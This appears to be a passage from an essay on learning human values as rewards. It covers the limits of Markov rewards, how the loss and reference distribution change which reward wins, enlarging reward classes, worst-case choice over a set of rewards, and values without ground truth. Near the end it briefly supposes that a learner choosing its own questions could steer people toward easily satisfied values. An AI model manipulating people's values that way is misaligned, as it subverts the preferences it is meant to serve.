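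Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small simulated environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of them. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that fits perfectly in one kitchen may fail in another.

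*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds the same limitation in three broad families of tasks. The first contains every way of combining several objectives except a weighted sum. The second covers standard forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third contains tasks about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the starting point".

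A reward should rank all possible behaviours correctly, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, and the ranking of the others then matters. If only the best behaviour mattered, a Markov reward could single out any fixed rule that assigns one action to each state.

### Two choices that the judgments don't supply

When no reward in the class matches a person's judgments, the best one depends on the loss and the reference distribution, as with the restaurant that served only the hotter dishes. Those judgments don't determine either one, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite rewards.

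Suppose a person holds the Kantian view, and the learner's class contains only "happier is better" and "unhappier is better". Each comparison is between one person being happy and the same person being unhappy. If 70% of the general population is virtuous, "happier is better" is wrong on 30% of comparisons drawn from it and is the best reward in the class. But suppose a criminal court will use the learned reward, and only 20% of the people who come before it are virtuous. If the reference distribution represents the court's cases, "unhappier is better" is wrong on only 20% of comparisons and becomes the best reward, even though the person's judgments are the same. Both distributions are defensible, because the first gives everyone equal weight and the second reflects the decisions the court will make.

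The choice of loss can also reverse the result. Suppose, for the general population again, that the person minds mistakes about vicious people three times as much as mistakes about virtuous ones. If the loss reflects this, "happier is better" has a loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and "unhappier is better" has a loss of 0.7. A single comparison shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so the weights have to come from elsewhere.

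Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which accuracy alone favours the wrong reward. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A learner that identifies the goal but gets the plan slightly wrong might be right on only 98%. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on "important" predictions that are closely tied to the reward. Here, counting day 100 more than twice as heavily as other days could reverse the ranking, but the designer would already need to know something about the person's values to pick out that day.

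*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a similar problem in philosophy, where judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. When no candidate reward fits, the reference distribution and the loss serve as that standard, and the designer usually chooses both.

The same choice can determine whose values a system learns. Suppose 100 frequent users answer 20 comparisons each, 900 occasional users answer one each, and the two groups disagree about everything. The frequent users win by 2,000 to 900 if every answer counts equally, but the occasional users win by 900 to 100 if every person does. An agnostic learner could converge with a valid guarantee under either weighting, but to a different group's values.

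### Enlarging the class

One response is to enlarge the class until some reward in it is almost right. The best argument for this is that the choice of reference distribution matters less when the error is small. Suppose a reward is wrong on a share ν of comparisons from one distribution, and no comparison is more than C times as likely under a second distribution as under the first. The reward is then wrong on at most a share Cν of comparisons from the second. With C = 10, lowering ν from 1% to 0.1% lowers this limit from 10% to 1%.

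In principle, we can almost always enlarge the class enough to represent the values. Brown argues that nearly any evaluation of whole situations becomes additive if we divide the situations into suitable parts. For the Kantian view, we could add a feature that is present only when a person is both virtuous and happy. If happiness has a weight of −1 and the combination a weight of 2, happiness makes a situation better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. The cook's problem has a similar solution. If the state at dinner includes what the cook served for lunch, a Markov reward can favour serving something different. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also describes resolving a counterexample to Markov rewards by constructing new states.

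The difficulty is that this can take many parts. Brown's construction has as many basic parts as there are distinct whole situations, about a million for 20 yes-or-no features. The table applies the earlier DHM bound to ten yes-or-no features with precision ε = 0.01, omitting constants and θ. The values of ν are illustrative assumptions.

| What the reward includes | Number of weights | Assumed ν | Approximate answers needed | Guaranteed error |
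|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single features | 10 | 10% | 1,200 | 11% |
| Single features and pairs | 55 | 3% | 1,700 | 4% |
| All combinations | 1,023 | 0% | 22,000 | 1% |

Adding pairs is worthwhile here because the lower ν offsets most of the increase in answers needed to fit the extra weights. Adding every combination requires about 13 times as many answers to reduce the error by another three percentage points.

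A large class also produces ties. With 1,023 weights and 500 answers, there are at least 523 independent ways to change the weights without affecting any of the reward differences in those comparisons. The resulting rewards fit the answers equally well but can lead to different actions. The learner's prior, or its penalty on large weights, then determines which of them the learner favors, so the designer's choices still influence the result.

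A learner also cannot assume that enlarging the class has worked. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant explain that realizability requires the learner's prior to give the true world some probability. This is reasonable for someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can be much more complex than it. A real agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it has no room for a complete model of that world, which would have to include the agent itself.

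Learning values raises the same problem, because people care about much of the world, including what machines do. Suppose a diner dislikes being predictable. When the learner announces which of two dishes it predicts they will choose, they choose the other. A richer class might change the prediction, but the diner would still choose the other dish. No class makes the announced predictions correct, because the diner's choice depends on what the learner announces.

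### Acting cautiously on a set of rewards

A second response is to keep several rewards and look for actions acceptable under all of them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an AI system should not have a single utility function, partly because ethicists have proved that some independent objectives resist being combined into one.

One way to do this is imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning and decision-making on this idea. Each of its hypotheses is a convex set of distributions.

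In one of Kosoy's examples, the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and one hypothesis is that every odd-numbered digit is zero. The corresponding set contains every distribution for which this holds, whatever probabilities it assigns to the even-numbered digits. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if the even-numbered digits follow a pattern too complex for the learner to represent. The approach suits unrealizable problems because the learner needs only a true partial description of the world.

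To choose an action, the learner calculates the expected reward under every distribution in the set and assumes the lowest. It then picks the action for which this worst case is best:

choose the action a that maximizes the minimum, over all p in the set, of the expected reward of a under p

The same rule works for a set of rewards. In the seasoning example, suppose "hotter is better" gives a dish of heat h a score of h, and "milder is better" gives it a score of 1 − h. The lower of the two scores is highest at h = 0.5, so the cautious cook serves that dish. Neither reward ranks it first, but its regret is only 0.1, which is less than the cook would incur by following either reward.

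Skalse and Abate prove that a worst-case objective of this kind generally cannot be reduced to a single Markov reward. The seasoning example shows why. If the cook tosses a coin to choose between heats of 0 and 1, the expected score is 0.5 under both rewards, so the worst case is 0.5, whereas serving either dish for certain has a worst case of 0. No single reward can give a coin toss a higher expected score than both of its outcomes. A weakness of the rule is that it rates the coin toss equal to a dish of heat 0.5, even though the person would be 0.5 away from their ideal on average with the toss and only 0.1 away with the dish.

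Critics say the rule is too pessimistic, because uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect the worst. Suppose we add a third reward that gives −10 to any dish hotter than 0.1 and 1 to every other dish. The cook now serves a dish of heat 0.1, with a regret of 0.5, however little evidence there is for the new reward. If the set contains every possible reward within some range, all dishes have the same worst case, so the rule can't rank them.

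A softer rule would take a weighted average of the worst and best scores. With the original two rewards, the cook serves the dish of heat 0.5 only if the worst score gets more than half the weight. With equal weights, all dishes tie, and with less weight on the worst score, the cook serves one of the two extremes. The good result therefore depends on pessimism as well as on keeping both rewards.

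One defence of pessimism is that an agent can improve only what it can predict. It uses its resources to achieve results it understands, while everything else changes by chance or gets worse because it loses those resources. This argument supports some caution about the parts of the world the agent does not model, but it does not show that the agent should always assume the worst.

The rule also needs a common scale for the rewards. Multiplying every "milder is better" score by ten would not change how that reward ranks the dishes, but the cautious cook would now serve a dish of heat 0.91, where h equals 10(1 − h). Someone has to decide how scores under one reward compare with those under another, because the person's comparisons cannot determine this if they contain no noise.

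### Values without a prior fact

Both of these responses assume that the person already has values for the learner to approximate or at least respect. Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, doubts that humans have a complete, unchanging set of values to learn. Small changes in context can alter which value should guide a decision. Leaving a party early is usually fine, for example, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. Many learners allow for human mistakes, but Saarinen suggests that this still assumes an "ultimate" reward function from which people sometimes depart.

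On this view, the learner should take part in a process for settling on values. Saarinen considers one from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who study how people can agree when they have no common unit for comparing their satisfaction. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Each has an opinion about the ratio

(Alice's best outcome − Alice's worst) / (Bob's best outcome − Bob's worst)

They take turns moving closer to each other's estimate until they agree, and Alice gets the cookie if the final ratio is above 1. Suppose Alice starts at 2 and Bob at 0.5. They might settle on 1.5 if Bob concedes more, which gives Alice the cookie, or on 0.7 if Alice concedes more, which gives it to Bob. Narens and Skyrms regard the result as a convention, which could have been different without anyone making a mistake. The process also provides the common scale that the cautious rule lacked.

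Richard Pettigrew applies a similar idea to a single person whose values change over time. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding how much of their income to save for retirement. Their future self gives 10 points to saving 15% and 4 to saving 10%, their present self gives 6 and 9, and their past self gives 3 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15% has the higher average, 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests considering how much past selves sacrificed and how much future selves will have in common with the present one, but gives no fixed formula for the weights.

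A third process, from Abram Demski, starts with several collections of question-answering systems that people consider safe. Systems from different collections propose new collections and ways of judging them, and only the highest-ranked members advance to the next round. This repeats until further rounds change nothing, though people can restart it if their values change.

The case for this third response is strongest when questioning helps to form the preferences it is supposed to measure. Keswani and colleagues say that moral judgments may violate the assumption that preferences do not depend on the sequence of questions. If someone has no settled view on how to ration kidneys until they have thought through a series of cases, there may be no earlier reward for the learner to recover. The relevant question is then whether the process that shaped their view was good.

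However, without a prior fact to learn, it is hard to say when a learner has made a mistake. CAL's final reward depends on the order of its questions, and a designer could excuse any result as a convention. A learner that chooses its own questions could even steer people towards values that are easy to satisfy. To rule this out, we would need standards for a fair process, and choosing those standards raises Petersen's problem again.

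The view also fits some judgments better than others. The person in the seasoning example gives the same answers in any order, and a learner that ends on "milder is better" is wrong about most of them, whatever process led it there. A designer could identify such judgments by giving people the same comparisons in different orders and contexts. Where the answers stay the same, the learner has something to get right, even if the person's values as a whole are unsettled.
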